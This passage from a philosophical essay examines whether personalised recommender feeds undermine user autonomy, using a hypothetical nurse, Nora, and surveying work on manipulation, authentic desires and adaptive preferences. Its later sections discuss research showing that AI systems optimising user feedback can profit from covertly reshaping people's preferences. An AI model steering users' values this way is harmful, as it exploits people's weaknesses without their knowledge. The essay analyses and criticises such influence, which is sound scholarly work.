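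Platforms also correct for some of this. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a like, and a post that is certain to be clickbait loses as many points as one that is certain to be shared gains. But the correction depends on what the company classes as clickbait rather than on what a particular user thinks of the post.

### Motives that are one's own

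Prunkl, who wants researchers to test whether users endorse their decisions, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own and do not result from manipulative or distorting influences. Agency requires that she can act on them, which means having meaningful options. A racially biased algorithm that keeps a patient from getting health care reduces his agency, even if his motives remain his own. Nora's complaint is about authenticity, since she was free to put the phone down. But software could also reduce agency if people hand over so many decisions that they lose the competence to make them.

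Prunkl draws on Christman's account of authenticity, in which a desire is authentic if and only if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. This condition is weaker than endorsement. A man who watches the same quiz show every evening may not particularly approve of the habit, but he wouldn't feel alienated from it either. Replacing "would endorse" with "would not disown" makes the argument more plausible, because people neither endorse nor disown much of what they do with software. It also makes the argument harder to use against a feed, because a user's indifference no longer counts in the critic's favour.

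### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. They would normally accept a doctor's advert on a health website, but would condemn a psychiatrist's advert shown only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when those people probably feel worst.

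They think manipulation undermines autonomy because it can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen and can lead them to act for reasons that aren't their own. The second can happen even when the end is good. Someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and one day finds it gone would be happy, but might also be confused and suspicious. If a well-meaning manipulator had secretly got rid of the habit, he would have made the person healthier but also "opaque to himself".

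This argument and the numbered one can lead to different conclusions. The shoe buyer who doesn't mind when he learns about the model's gaze endorses his purchase, so under the numbered argument nothing is wrong. Susser and colleagues would still count a harm if the advertiser meant to exploit his reflexes, though they accept that benefits can sometimes outweigh such harms. They also describe how, when drivers tried to log off, Uber reminded them how close they were to an earnings goal. Many drivers probably understood what the company was doing. A driver who understood this, drove for another hour and regretted it could complain that he doesn't endorse his choice, but not, by this definition, that he was manipulated.

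Comparing what people do with and without a system can miss hidden influence. If a covert prompt leads Nora to ring her mother five minutes earlier than she otherwise would have, it changes her reason for ringing but hardly changes her behaviour.

Nora knows that an algorithm chooses her clips, but she may not know that it has learned to show her rescued dogs when she is tired. Some of its influence may therefore still be hidden from her. *Recommender Systems and Autonomy* (Djeffal, Hitrova and Magrani) cites research in which people who knew about algorithms remained confident of their autonomy and did not take into account how algorithms might influence them.

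The requirement that manipulation be intentional is more of a problem. The company intended Nora to watch more, but perhaps nobody there knows that the system does this by exploiting her tiredness. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe two views of a computer's purposes, that it inherits them from its makers or that it counts as a goal-directed agent itself. Neither clearly settles whether anyone intended to exploit her. It seems more sensible to say that a company intends such an effect once it knows about it and chooses to keep it. A company could then begin manipulating its users without changing its system, if it learned of the effect from its own research and chose to keep it.

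### Influence that adapts

A nudge, in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's sense, changes people's behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, contrasts a speed hump, which is the same for every car, with Google Maps, which works out a new route from the driver's current position if she ignores a suggested turn. Yeung calls adaptive, personalised nudges like this hypernudges. They respond to the user's behaviour and to trends across the population, and they send data back to the company, which can use the data elsewhere.

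She objects that a company may use hypernudges for illegitimate purposes, as critics thought Facebook did when it altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether emotions spread between users. She also argues that deliberately exploiting people's irrational tendencies, even for good purposes, shows contempt for their ability to reason about their own lives.

The comparison with Google Maps partly undermines her argument. Constant correction helps a driver reach a destination she chose. Nora set no goal when she opened the app, so the correction serves the company's goal of keeping her there. Adaptation makes an influence more powerful, but whether this is bad for the user's autonomy depends largely on whose goal it serves.

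Yeung is also troubled that one change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once. This is a good reason to worry about Facebook's power, but weaker evidence that it undermines autonomy, because a million people can each lose a trivial amount of control without any of them losing much. Her account of how hypernudges work relies on priming, which has replicated poorly, but she doesn't need it, because people rarely look past the first page or two of search results, so whoever orders the results can influence what they read.

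In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy denies that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that a well-designed nudge presents reasons to mental mechanisms whose job is to respond to them. A diner who picks the dish at the top of the menu may be sensibly treating its position as the kitchen's recommendation. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2023) similarly holds that a person can reason well while someone nudges her. This view is convincing where the nudge carries true information. The top place in a feed gives Nora a reason to watch only if the ranking reflects something she cares about. If the ranking reflects predicted viewing time, a clip's top place is a good reason to watch it only to the extent that she is glad to have watched the clips she watches longest.

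### Whom the feed takes people to be

Bonicalzi and colleagues think autonomy involves both acting on motives one recognises as one's own and responding to reasons. They think a recommender threatens autonomy when it leads people to act on motives they would have rejected, given enough time and attention, or when its influence bypasses their reflection altogether. They deny that it threatens autonomy merely by getting people to do things they would not otherwise have chosen.

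They also worry about how recommenders affect identity. A recommender groups users by their behaviour and shows them what suits the group. Users' responses then strengthen the classification. After a while, someone may think of herself as an avid follower of a certain kind of news, although it wasn't important to her before.

In Brown's invented example, Farah, a progressive Muslim living in London, notices that her feed is full of content for conservative Muslims. She concludes that she must behave like one, so she decides to see less of her conservative relatives. In fact, the system was responding to her neighbourhood. She may fully endorse her decision, and even her reasons for it, but one of those reasons is a false belief about herself.

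How often this happens is unknown. Bonicalzi and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure the frequency. They also point out that people's ideas of themselves constantly change with their surroundings. A recommender's model of someone's tastes may sometimes be more accurate than her own.

One useful distinction is between being autonomous and having a right to be treated as autonomous. If an experienced user sees through every misleading headline on a site, the site has not reduced her control over her life, but its owners have still failed to respect her. A critic who cannot show that a system changed anyone's behaviour may therefore still have a complaint about how the company treats people, though not about undermined autonomy.

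### Acting without reflecting

People drive home, type and speak their first language without reflecting, and these actions are plainly their own. These examples would defeat an argument that required actual reflection, but Susser and colleagues require only that people be able to reflect on their motives and endorse them, which a good typist can easily do. By the same standard, a critic can't count scrolling as unendorsed just because it is mindless.

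The philosopher Nomy Arpaly raises a more serious problem, which is that people can reflect and still get the answer wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds he can't. *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007) sets out her central claim that people deserve praise for responding to what actually makes an action right. On this view, Huck deserves praise for helping Jim even though he thinks he is doing wrong. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) argue that praise and blame should depend on how well the motives behind an action fit into the whole person. Motives fit well if they are deep and don't conflict with other deep parts of the person.

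Something similar could happen with an app. Suppose Nora decides, after much thought, to cut off contact with her brother, who owes her money. The app shows her an old photo of them together and suggests getting in touch, and she rings him. She thinks this was weak of her, and she still thinks so later. But she has been loyal to difficult people all her life, so ringing him may express who she is better than her decision did.

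One reply is that Huck would have endorsed helping Jim if he had reflected better, and two alternative readings of the novel make this more plausible. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) argues that Arpaly confuses unreflective responsiveness with an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* argues that Huck is morally incapable of betraying Jim because of his sense of who he is. If either is right, Huck's better view was already forming. But the reply is risky, because if "reflecting better" just means reaching the right answer, the test no longer depends on the person's own view, and anyone who thinks Nora is wrong about her brother can overrule her.

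It is better to accept that Huck acts well without governing himself by his own judgement. Arpaly might agree and ask why self-control should matter so much. According to a review that shares the title of her book, *Unprincipled Virtue*, she criticises the idea that autonomy as self-control is the basis of autonomy in the normative sense, roughly a person's claim to make her own decisions. If she is right, Nora's failure to follow her own judgement doesn't weaken her claim to make up her own mind about her brother. She also has that claim against the phone company, which profits whenever she picks up the phone.

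A platform also can't use Arpaly's cases to argue that clicks reveal people's true selves. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that even philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves. And Arpaly and Schroeder's theory requires motives to be deep, which a click can't establish. Their theory also implies that Nora's late-night viewing expresses very little of her, because her wish for another clip at ten to two disappears soon after she puts the phone down, while her concern for her patients affects most of what she does.

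### The user's own weakness

Nobody forced Nora to keep watching, so a defender of the feed could say that she gave in to temptation. Sebo (2014) argues in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* that people have partly different desires and beliefs in different situations, so someone can rationally do what is best for "part of me" while acting against what she thinks is best for "me". On this view, the part of Nora that wanted another clip was still Nora, and giving in to it may have been rational.

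But attributing the night to weakness of will concedes much of the charge, because a person who acts against her own judgement is failing to govern herself. The remaining question is whether the feed contributed to that failure. Suppose a thousand nurses have all resolved to stop at midnight, and researchers randomly give half of them a personalised feed and half a feed of the newest posts. On a typical night, 50% of the first group and 20% of the second break their rule. Weakness of will may explain why some nurses in each group broke it, but it can't explain why more did in the first, since random assignment should make the groups about equally weak-willed.

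A system can contribute to a lapse without removing the user's responsibility. If a friend knows about Nora's rule and rings every night at five to twelve with tempting gossip, she is weak to stay on the line, but he is also inconsiderate to ring. The comparison applies best to a company that knows its users are trying to stop. It would be unfair to a company whose videos are so good that people, on reflection, change their minds about bedtime.

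### One evening and a whole life

Philosophers distinguish local autonomy (governing oneself in a particular action) from global autonomy (governing one's life as a whole). Nora can lose control of a Tuesday night and still have chosen her job, her friends and where she lives. A critic who concludes from one regretted evening that the feed undermines her autonomy has moved from a claim about local autonomy to a claim about global autonomy.

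Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, distinguish the capacity to govern oneself from its exercise. Someone who spends a night watching clips against her better judgement fails to exercise that capacity, but the capacity itself may be intact. They also hold that violations of autonomy are worse in weightier matters. In an example they take from Charles Taylor, restricting someone's religion is a grave violation, while making her stop at a red light is hardly a violation. Most clip recommendations seem closer to the red light case.

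The best reply is that small failures can add up. Half an hour a night is about 180 hours a year. If Nora would otherwise have spent those hours on other trivial things, her life would be much the same. But suppose she wants to retrain as a midwife, and she ends up on the feed most of the evenings she sets aside for studying. Her local failures then stop her from leading the life she has chosen.

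Repeatedly failing to keep resolutions could also damage a person's capacity for autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat self-respect as part of autonomy, including a person's sense that she is able to run her own life. Someone who breaks a resolution every night may stop making resolutions, and a researcher counting broken resolutions would then mistakenly record an improvement. This damage is plausible, but testing for it would require following people over years.

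For most users, then, evidence of unwanted use supports only a claim about local autonomy. A claim about global autonomy is more plausible for heavy users, such as the minority of Allcott and colleagues' participants who had the most unwanted use.

### Shops, friends and novels

A bakery lets the smell of bread into the street, and a man who has resolved to eat less buys a bun and regrets it. The bakery induced a purchase he doesn't endorse, so the numbered argument applies to it too. One could accept that the bakery slightly reduced his autonomy, but then the argument gives no special reason to worry about feeds.

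Susser and colleagues reply that people can usually understand ordinary influences and allow for them. The man can smell the bread and could cross the road to avoid it. Customers in a shop all see the same shelves and can discuss them, whereas nobody else sees Nora's feed. Her feed can also adapt when she is about to stop reading, which a novel can't do.

Friends are a harder comparison, since they know people well and adapt to them. Brown argues that friends' recommendations help make people who they are, and are most useful when they come with reasons. If he tells his partner to take a new job because she would make a great manager, she can consider whether that is true. If he only says "you should", she has less to go on, and a feed's recommendations rarely come with even that much explanation.

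These differences are matters of degree, because a good salesman also adapts to each customer and some friends are manipulative. A personalised feed deserves harsher judgement than the bakery if it targets individuals' weaknesses in ways they can't easily detect or question, but not otherwise.

### Help with choosing

Djeffal and colleagues cite 2021 figures of 1,099 Instagram posts shared every second. Looking at one day's posts for a second each would take three years. Without a filter, nobody could meaningfully choose among them. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that recommenders can support autonomy by removing irrelevant options and, at their best, unreliable sources. Relying on a trustworthy guide can itself be a reasonable use of one's judgement.

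Recommenders can also help people understand themselves. Brown describes how the BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". The recommendations prompted her to question her identity without settling the question for her.

Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*. People who face complex decisions without help may be overwhelmed and lose agency, but if they accept help, they may lose autonomy to whoever controls how the choices are presented.

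The need for a filter doesn't justify every filter, however. Nora could have one that ranks clips by what she has asked to see, or that stops at midnight. The benefits also don't cancel the harm, because the same feed could introduce her to sign language and keep her awake before a shift. But the benefits still count against switching the feed off, because she would lose something she endorses if she would never have found the sign-language videos by herself.

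### Whether agency belongs to the user

In *Beyond Possessive Agency*, Mbioh objects to an assumption behind the whole debate, that individuals possess agency and platforms may interfere with it. British and European laws treat agency this way. Drawing on feminist theory and the work of Karen Barad, Mbioh argues that agency arises between the user and the platform and belongs to neither alone. On this view, when Nora watches another clip, she and the system have produced the action together.

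Mbioh's main evidence is that recommenders can predict measures such as watch time with over 90% accuracy, leaving almost no gap between what a system predicts and what users do. This evidence is weak. If people finish only 5% of clips, a program that always predicts "won't finish" is right 95% of the time without having influenced anyone. Mbioh also relies on the law of large numbers, which makes averages over many people predictable, but concedes that individual behaviour remains noisy. Accurate predictions of averages therefore can't show that Nora and the feed jointly made her choice at one o'clock.

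A milder relational view is more convincing. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that people need recognition from others to develop the capacity to govern themselves, and that this recognition is part of autonomy itself. If Nora keeps her midnight rule because her partner reminds her, her self-government depends on him but is not weakened by that. Critics can then object that the feed is a bad relationship for Nora because it makes it harder for her to live by her own judgement.

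Mbioh's stronger view would leave no individual autonomy for a platform to undermine. But Mbioh also wants the law to protect vulnerable users from being drawn in harmful directions. That requires some idea of what is bad for them, and their own considered opinion is the obvious place to start. The relational critique does expose a problem with asking what a user would have done without the system, because there may be no clear answer for someone who has used personalised feeds since she was ten.

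### Eight cases

Given these objections, a critic should defend a narrower claim than the numbered argument. The claim is that the system reduces a user's autonomy when it gets her to do something she would disown when calm and informed, and she would otherwise have done something she accepts. If this happens rarely and in small matters, it reduces only her local autonomy. The critic's case is stronger if the user could not easily have noticed the influence and allowed for it.

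The table shows whether the system undermines Nora's autonomy according to each position. "Hidden" means she doesn't know what the system is doing and couldn't easily find out. "In part" means the system affects either her ability to act on motives she accepts or her reflection, but not both. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is about praise and blame, so its column extends it to autonomy. Mbioh has no column because the relational critique rejects the question. Where the system only predicted what Nora did, every answer is no, even if she disowns the action, because the system made no difference to it. A company that tried to manipulate her and failed would still have shown her disrespect.

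| Type of case | Example | Prunkl | Susser and colleagues | Yeung | Bonicalzi and colleagues | Arpaly and Schroeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed, induced, open | An app reminds her about choir practice, as she asked, and she goes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Endorsed, induced, hidden | The company deliberately advertises the choir to her when she is lonely. She has always loved singing, joins, and is still glad when she finds out | No | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
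| Endorsed, predicted, open | An app suggests ringing her mother when she is already dialling | No | No | No | No | No |
| Endorsed, predicted, hidden | The feed puts first the football results she was about to look up | No | No | No | No | No |
| Not endorsed, induced, open | A photo with a suggestion to get in touch leads her to ring her brother against her considered judgement | Yes | No | Only if the company's purpose is illegitimate | In part | No |
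| Not endorsed, induced, hidden | The company knows that its feed exploits her tiredness to keep her up before a shift, and leaves it running | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not endorsed, predicted, open | A shop's app offers her usual wine, which she was going to order anyway and wishes she wouldn't | No | No | No | No | No |
| Not endorsed, predicted, hidden | The shop sets the wine aside before she orders it | No | No | No | No | No |

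## When the system has shaped the endorsement itself

So far Nora has disowned her late nights. In the next hypothetical case, she approves of her evenings online. A year ago she read the news for ten minutes over dinner. Her feed gradually showed her more posts about cheats, bullies and corrupt officials, and she now spends two hours on them every evening, mostly angry. Researchers explain how the feed works, show her a record of her evenings and ask her about them on several calm Sundays. Each time she says she is glad to spend them this way. She thinks most people pay too little attention to the news, as she once did.

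She meets nearly every standard of endorsement. She wants the desire for the next post to be the one that moves her (Frankfurt), ranks these evenings highly when she is calm (Watson), has a policy of reading the posts daily (Bratman) and values herself as someone who pays attention (Korsgaard). These standards compare a person's present attitudes with one another, and a year with the feed may have changed all of those attitudes together.

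Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), he argued that if someone identifies with what moves her, the causes of that identification make no difference to whether she acts freely. Dworkin is a partial exception, because he also required that outside influences not subvert a person's reflection. But that requirement needs an account of which influences subvert reflection and which improve it. Without one, a critic who can object only to behaviour that users disown could not object in Nora's case, even if they could prove that the feed caused the whole change.

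### The history of a desire

John Christman's condition on the history of a desire is meant for cases like this. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes the conditions Christman set out in 1991. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if she paid attention to its development and did not resist it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must also not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman's reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), extends the model from desires to values and character traits, which a feed might also change.

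Whether Nora would have objected to the change depends on how much of it she saw at once. If someone had told her on the first evening that within a year she would be angry for two hours a night, she would have deleted the app. But if she had checked on her tastes once a week, she might never have objected, because she would have changed a little by each check too. The forecast seems the fairer test, because weekly checks can let through a change of any size if it is slow enough.

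Resistance at the time can also be a poor guide to autonomy. A boy who resisted every piano lesson may grow into a man who loves playing. His love of the piano isn't autonomous under the 1991 conditions, which seems wrong.

Christman's later version, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), has the person look back instead. Prunkl draws on this test of alienation, and Quante (2012) quotes it in full in *Autonomous by default*. The person must be competent to reflect and act. It must also be true that she would not be alienated from a value if she reflected on it at length, in varied conditions, knowing how it arose and with nothing distorting her reflection. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the value can't be part of an acceptable story of her life.

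The pianist passes easily, and Nora probably does too, since she believes the feed made her more aware. The verdict then depends on what counts as distortion. Leaving out the follow-up reports that found many of the officials innocent would be a distortion. If the posts were true and fairly chosen, it is hard to name a distortion without assuming that her new values are bad.

Quante objects that Christman's condition seems to exclude only deep alienation, in which a person can't present even a minimally settled sense of herself. Nora could be uneasy about her evenings most of the time and still meet the condition. But if it excluded every kind of alienation, it would be as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement that Christman wanted to avoid. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous until someone raises a specific challenge. This is a sensible way to treat users. Nora shouldn't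 have to prove where her interest in corruption came from, but evidence that her feed had hidden the follow-up reports would be a good reason to ask.

One of Mele's best-known cases shows why the history of a person's values might matter to their autonomy. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes Ann, a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she loves it, and Beth, an equally talented colleague who prefers a more varied life. Their dean wants more publications, so he has psychologists study Ann and brainwashers secretly give Beth the same values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of it just as wholeheartedly. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

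Christman's 1991 conditions lead to the same conclusion, since the old Beth would have resisted. His 2009 version may not. If the brainwashers were thorough, Beth might call what they did the best thing that ever happened to her, even after learning about it. To reach the same conclusion, Christman would have to say that they had distorted her reflection as well.

Nora's case is somewhere between Ann's and Beth's. She opened the app herself, read the posts and could have argued with them. But the feed selected posts that kept her reading, whether or not they gave her good reasons to care.

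The origin of a desire may also be innocent. *Beyond History* explains that Mele thinks full autonomy concerns whether a person keeps her attitudes and how they influence her behaviour, as well as how she acquired them. If Nora learned to hate corruption from her father, there may be nothing wrong with how she acquired that attitude. She could still complain that the feed revives her anger every evening when it would otherwise have faded.

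In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) propose a more modest condition, that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one side. Afterwards, the participants' own opinions tended towards that side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't.

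People can easily miss an influence, but noticing that an assistant is biased is different from noticing that you have changed. Nora could notice a change in herself by rereading her old messages. The words "in principle" make the condition easy to meet. It is a reasonable minimum, but meeting it isn't enough to show that a change was her own.

### Sour grapes and hostages

In a fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that he doesn't want them. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls this adaptive preference formation. People's wants adjust to the options they have without their intending it, and Elster denies that such wants are autonomous. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want something else, as a runner with a bad knee might set out to enjoy swimming.

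The fable only partly fits Nora's case. The fox adapted to a lack of grapes, whereas the feed gave Nora more of something, and she could still have read the news for ten minutes. The fable would fit better if her friends had stopped calling because she was always busy, and she had then decided that she never much liked company.

Even then the adaptation might be harmless. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adapted preferences are rational and worth pursuing. The runner might drift into loving the pool, and it would be odd to tell him that he doesn't really love it. Bruckner separates good adaptations from bad ones by whether the person endorses them. That test works for the runner, but it can't settle a case where the endorsement itself is in doubt.

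Greene and colleagues suggest that users of manipulative systems may develop a kind of Stockholm syndrome, coming to see their domination or addiction in a positive or neutral light. They compare this to what the economist Amartya Sen called "cheerful endurance", in which people adapt to unjust circumstances and report being satisfied. They therefore think researchers should study how preferences form, and measure well-being by what people are able to do as well as by how satisfied they are.

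Greene and colleagues add that few users would reflectively endorse such domination. But the users they have just described view it positively, perhaps after reflection. The two claims are consistent only if the endorsement that counts is someone else's, such as that of the user before the system changed her, and they don't say whose it is.

The comparison also shows how easily a critic can dismiss what people say. Stockholm syndrome is named after a 1973 bank robbery, after which hostages defended their captors and criticised the police. Psychiatric manuals do not list it as a disorder, and a hostage can have good reasons to fear armed police. Nora, too, may have reasons for her anger, and a critic who calls it a syndrome hasn't answered them.

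### Teachers and lovers

All values have causes outside the person. Nora's devotion to her patients came from a grandmother and a good ward sister, and she chose neither. If outside causes were enough to make a value inauthentic, nobody would have any authentic values.

Kanwal and Tran review plenty of evidence that people's values normally change. Values shift with age and economic security. Choosing between two things can make people value the chosen one more, especially if they had no strong preference before. Some influences on values are deliberate. Aristotle thought moral education should train desire through habit, and public health programmes try to reduce people's desire to smoke.

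This objection defeats any theory that requires values to have no outside causes, but Christman's and Mele's theories allow outside causes and distinguish between them. A good music teacher changes what her pupils care about by getting them to hear things they had missed. They can ask questions and disagree, and the lessons still work if she tells them exactly what she is doing. The dean's plan for Beth depended on secrecy, because she would have refused if she had known about it.

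Love is a harder case because few people reason their way into it, and it can change someone's values within a month. But people in love usually know that this has happened, and they tend to keep their new values anyway. An exception would be a man who learns that his girlfriend read his diary before they met and pretended to share his tastes. His complaint would be rather like Beth's.

Small children can't resist or assess an influence, so the 1991 conditions are hard to apply to them. The 2009 version works better because it relies on the judgment of the adult they become. But it can't help someone decide in advance what kind of adult to raise, and a company designing a feed is in a similar position if its choice of feed affects who its users will be.

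### Two Noras

Computer scientists face the same problem when they have to choose whose preferences a system should maximise. Suppose Nora initially rates an evening with a calm feed 6 out of 10 and an evening with an outrage feed 2. Using the outrage feed changes her ratings to 3 for the calm feed and 8 for the outrage feed. Using the calm feed leaves her ratings unchanged.

| | Calm feed | Outrage feed |
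|---|---|---|
| Initial Nora | 6 | 2 |
| Outraged Nora | 3 | 8 |

If Nora's final self judges, the outrage feed wins 8 to 6, because she scores each feed as the person she is after using it. This rule rewards a company for making users easier to please. It also, in effect, compares scores from different people. Outraged Nora may give higher scores to everything she likes, so her 8 doesn't necessarily mean she is better off than initial Nora was at 6.

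If Nora's initial self judges, the calm feed wins by 6 to 2. This protects her from outrage, but it can also prevent growth. Suppose the alternative were a month of sign-language lessons instead of the outrage feed. At first Nora finds an evening of lessons dull and rates it 2. By the end of the month she is chatting with deaf patients and rates the lessons 8, while her old calm feed seems rather empty and gets a 3. These are the same ratings as in the outrage case, so the rule that blocks the outrage feed also blocks the lessons.

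Requiring both selves to prefer a change blocks both outrage and the lessons, because initial Nora objects to each. It also protects whatever comes first. If Nora is already outraged and a reformer proposes the calm feed, outraged Nora objects, and she stays outraged. The rule would still allow a change from the calm feed to careful investigative reporting if initial Nora rated the reporting 7 and outraged Nora rated it 5, because each would score it higher than the calm feed.

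### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work through this problem in general. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one fixed reward function scores everything. They replace it with a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each state of mind $\theta$ that the person might reach. The system's action $a_t$ can change the outside world $s$ and the person's mind together:

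$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each possible self scores every action, including actions taken while the person is in a different state of mind. Initial Nora, for instance, can rate what happens to outraged Nora. If no single policy is best by every self's scores, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. Someone then has to choose which selves' scores to add up. After that choice, the problem becomes an ordinary one to which standard methods apply.

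The simplest choice is to score each moment by the self who lives through it. Changing the person can then raise the total score in the long run, as in the earlier example of the outrage feed. If one evening of outrage changes Nora for good, $n$ evenings of it score $2 + 8(n-1)$, which beats the calm feed's $6n$ from the fourth evening on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two possible selves and an irreversible change. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough period the highest-scoring policy always changes the person, however much she dislikes the process at first.

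They compare eight objectives and find a fault in each. The table applies each objective to ten evenings with Nora, assuming she would have the calm feed and stay as she is if the company used no learning system.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Choice for Nora | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each self scores her own evenings | Outrage, 74 to 60 | Often rewards changing people |
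| Final reward | The last self scores every evening | Outrage, 80 to 60 | Ignores all earlier selves, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | The first self scores every evening | Calm, 60 to 20 | Can lock people into old preferences or make their later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts | The selves she would have had without the system score the evenings | Calm, 60 to 20 | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still influence them badly |
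| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Calm | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | The current self scores only the next evening | Calm, 6 to 2 | Can still change people, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen self scores every evening | Depends on the chosen self | Someone has to decide which self is right, and the system may still push people away from it |
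| ParetoUD | Every self must score the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Calm | Often allows only doing nothing |

ParetoUD, short for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability", considers only policies that every self scores at least as high as inaction. From these, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. In Nora's case only the calm feed qualifies, because a single evening of outrage lowers initial Nora's total. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can do nothing that every self would welcome, its designers should ask whether to build it.

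Judging by the initial self has another fault besides blocking growth. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. If the assistant scores everything by his initial ambition, it should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this would make him lose the wishes that the objective was meant to respect.

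Carroll and colleagues also show that a better formula can't solve the problem. In one of their examples, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and welcome afterwards. In another, a digital trainer can nudge tired Diana off the sofa, which she would also dislike beforehand and welcome afterwards. Carroll and colleagues give both cases the same scores. Most people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone, and many would want the trainer to nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the scores can recommend both.

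Each self has a reason to exaggerate if its scores are supposed to outweigh the other's. This is a problem for the reply that Bob's scores must be wrong, because he should have rated becoming a conspiracy theorist low enough to outweigh all his later self's scores if that outcome were really so bad. If initial Nora lowers her score for outrage from 2 to −20, calm wins over ten evenings by 60 to 52. If outraged Nora responds by raising hers from 8 to 10, outrage wins again by 70 to 60, and the two selves keep changing their scores without reaching a stable result.

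A self in this model includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn from people's feedback can't reliably tell these apart. If Nora rates outrage higher because she has learned that a minister took bribes, the model treats her as changed in the same way as if she had become addicted to anger. Carroll and colleagues also find it strange to count a mere change of belief as a change of reward.

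### Limits on how far to change someone

Kanwal and Tran think a system that interacts with people for years can't avoid influencing their preferences, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Under their proposal, "Constructive Alignment", the system maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being over their whole interaction, within limits.

One limit rules out policies that leave the user, at the end of the period, with too strong a preference for some readily available alternative to what happened. Kanwal and Tran call this reflective endorsement. On its own it wouldn't stop the outrage feed, because Nora, once outraged, doesn't wish she had spent the year with the calm one. The result also depends on timing, since the same feed might pass if the period ends at midnight and fail if it ends the next morning.

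The other limits have to do most of the work against manipulation. Bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have under some baseline. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance between them at time $t$, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t,$$

where $B$ is a budget for the whole period and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance allowed at any one time. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula as written limits the distance from the baseline instead.

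The budget would stop the outrage feed, but over a long enough period a fixed budget also rules out permanent improvements. If the distance is the sum of the changes in Nora's two ratings, it is 3 + 6 = 9. This distance counts again every evening, so a budget of 90 runs out after ten evenings. A lasting love of sign language would use it up just as quickly, and even a lasting change of one point would use it up in 90 evenings.

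Kanwal and Tran partly avoid this by allowing different baselines. They suggest that in education the comparison might be with a human tutor. A good tutor would also have left Nora with a love of signing, so by that baseline the lessons use up little of the budget. This is sensible, but whoever picks the baseline has already decided which changes are good. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing with no intervention fails where people are already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

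Their remaining limits are easier to apply to some cases than others:

- Epistemic integrity forbids the system to make factual beliefs that shape preferences less accurate. This is probably Nora's best protection. Even if every post is true, two hours a day of corruption could lead her to overestimate how many officials are corrupt.
- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values. A half-converted Nora, who reads the posts but still values calm, would have such a conflict. A fully converted Nora would not, so this limit alone could favour finishing the conversion quickly.
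- Empowerment requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants, including her ability to change her mind.

Using these limits together is more promising than leaving the decision to any one self, because a policy that evades one limit may still violate another. But Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large any of the limits should be, and much depends on those numbers. Their proposal identifies what to measure but can't yet be used to decide Nora's case.

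### Asking about the change

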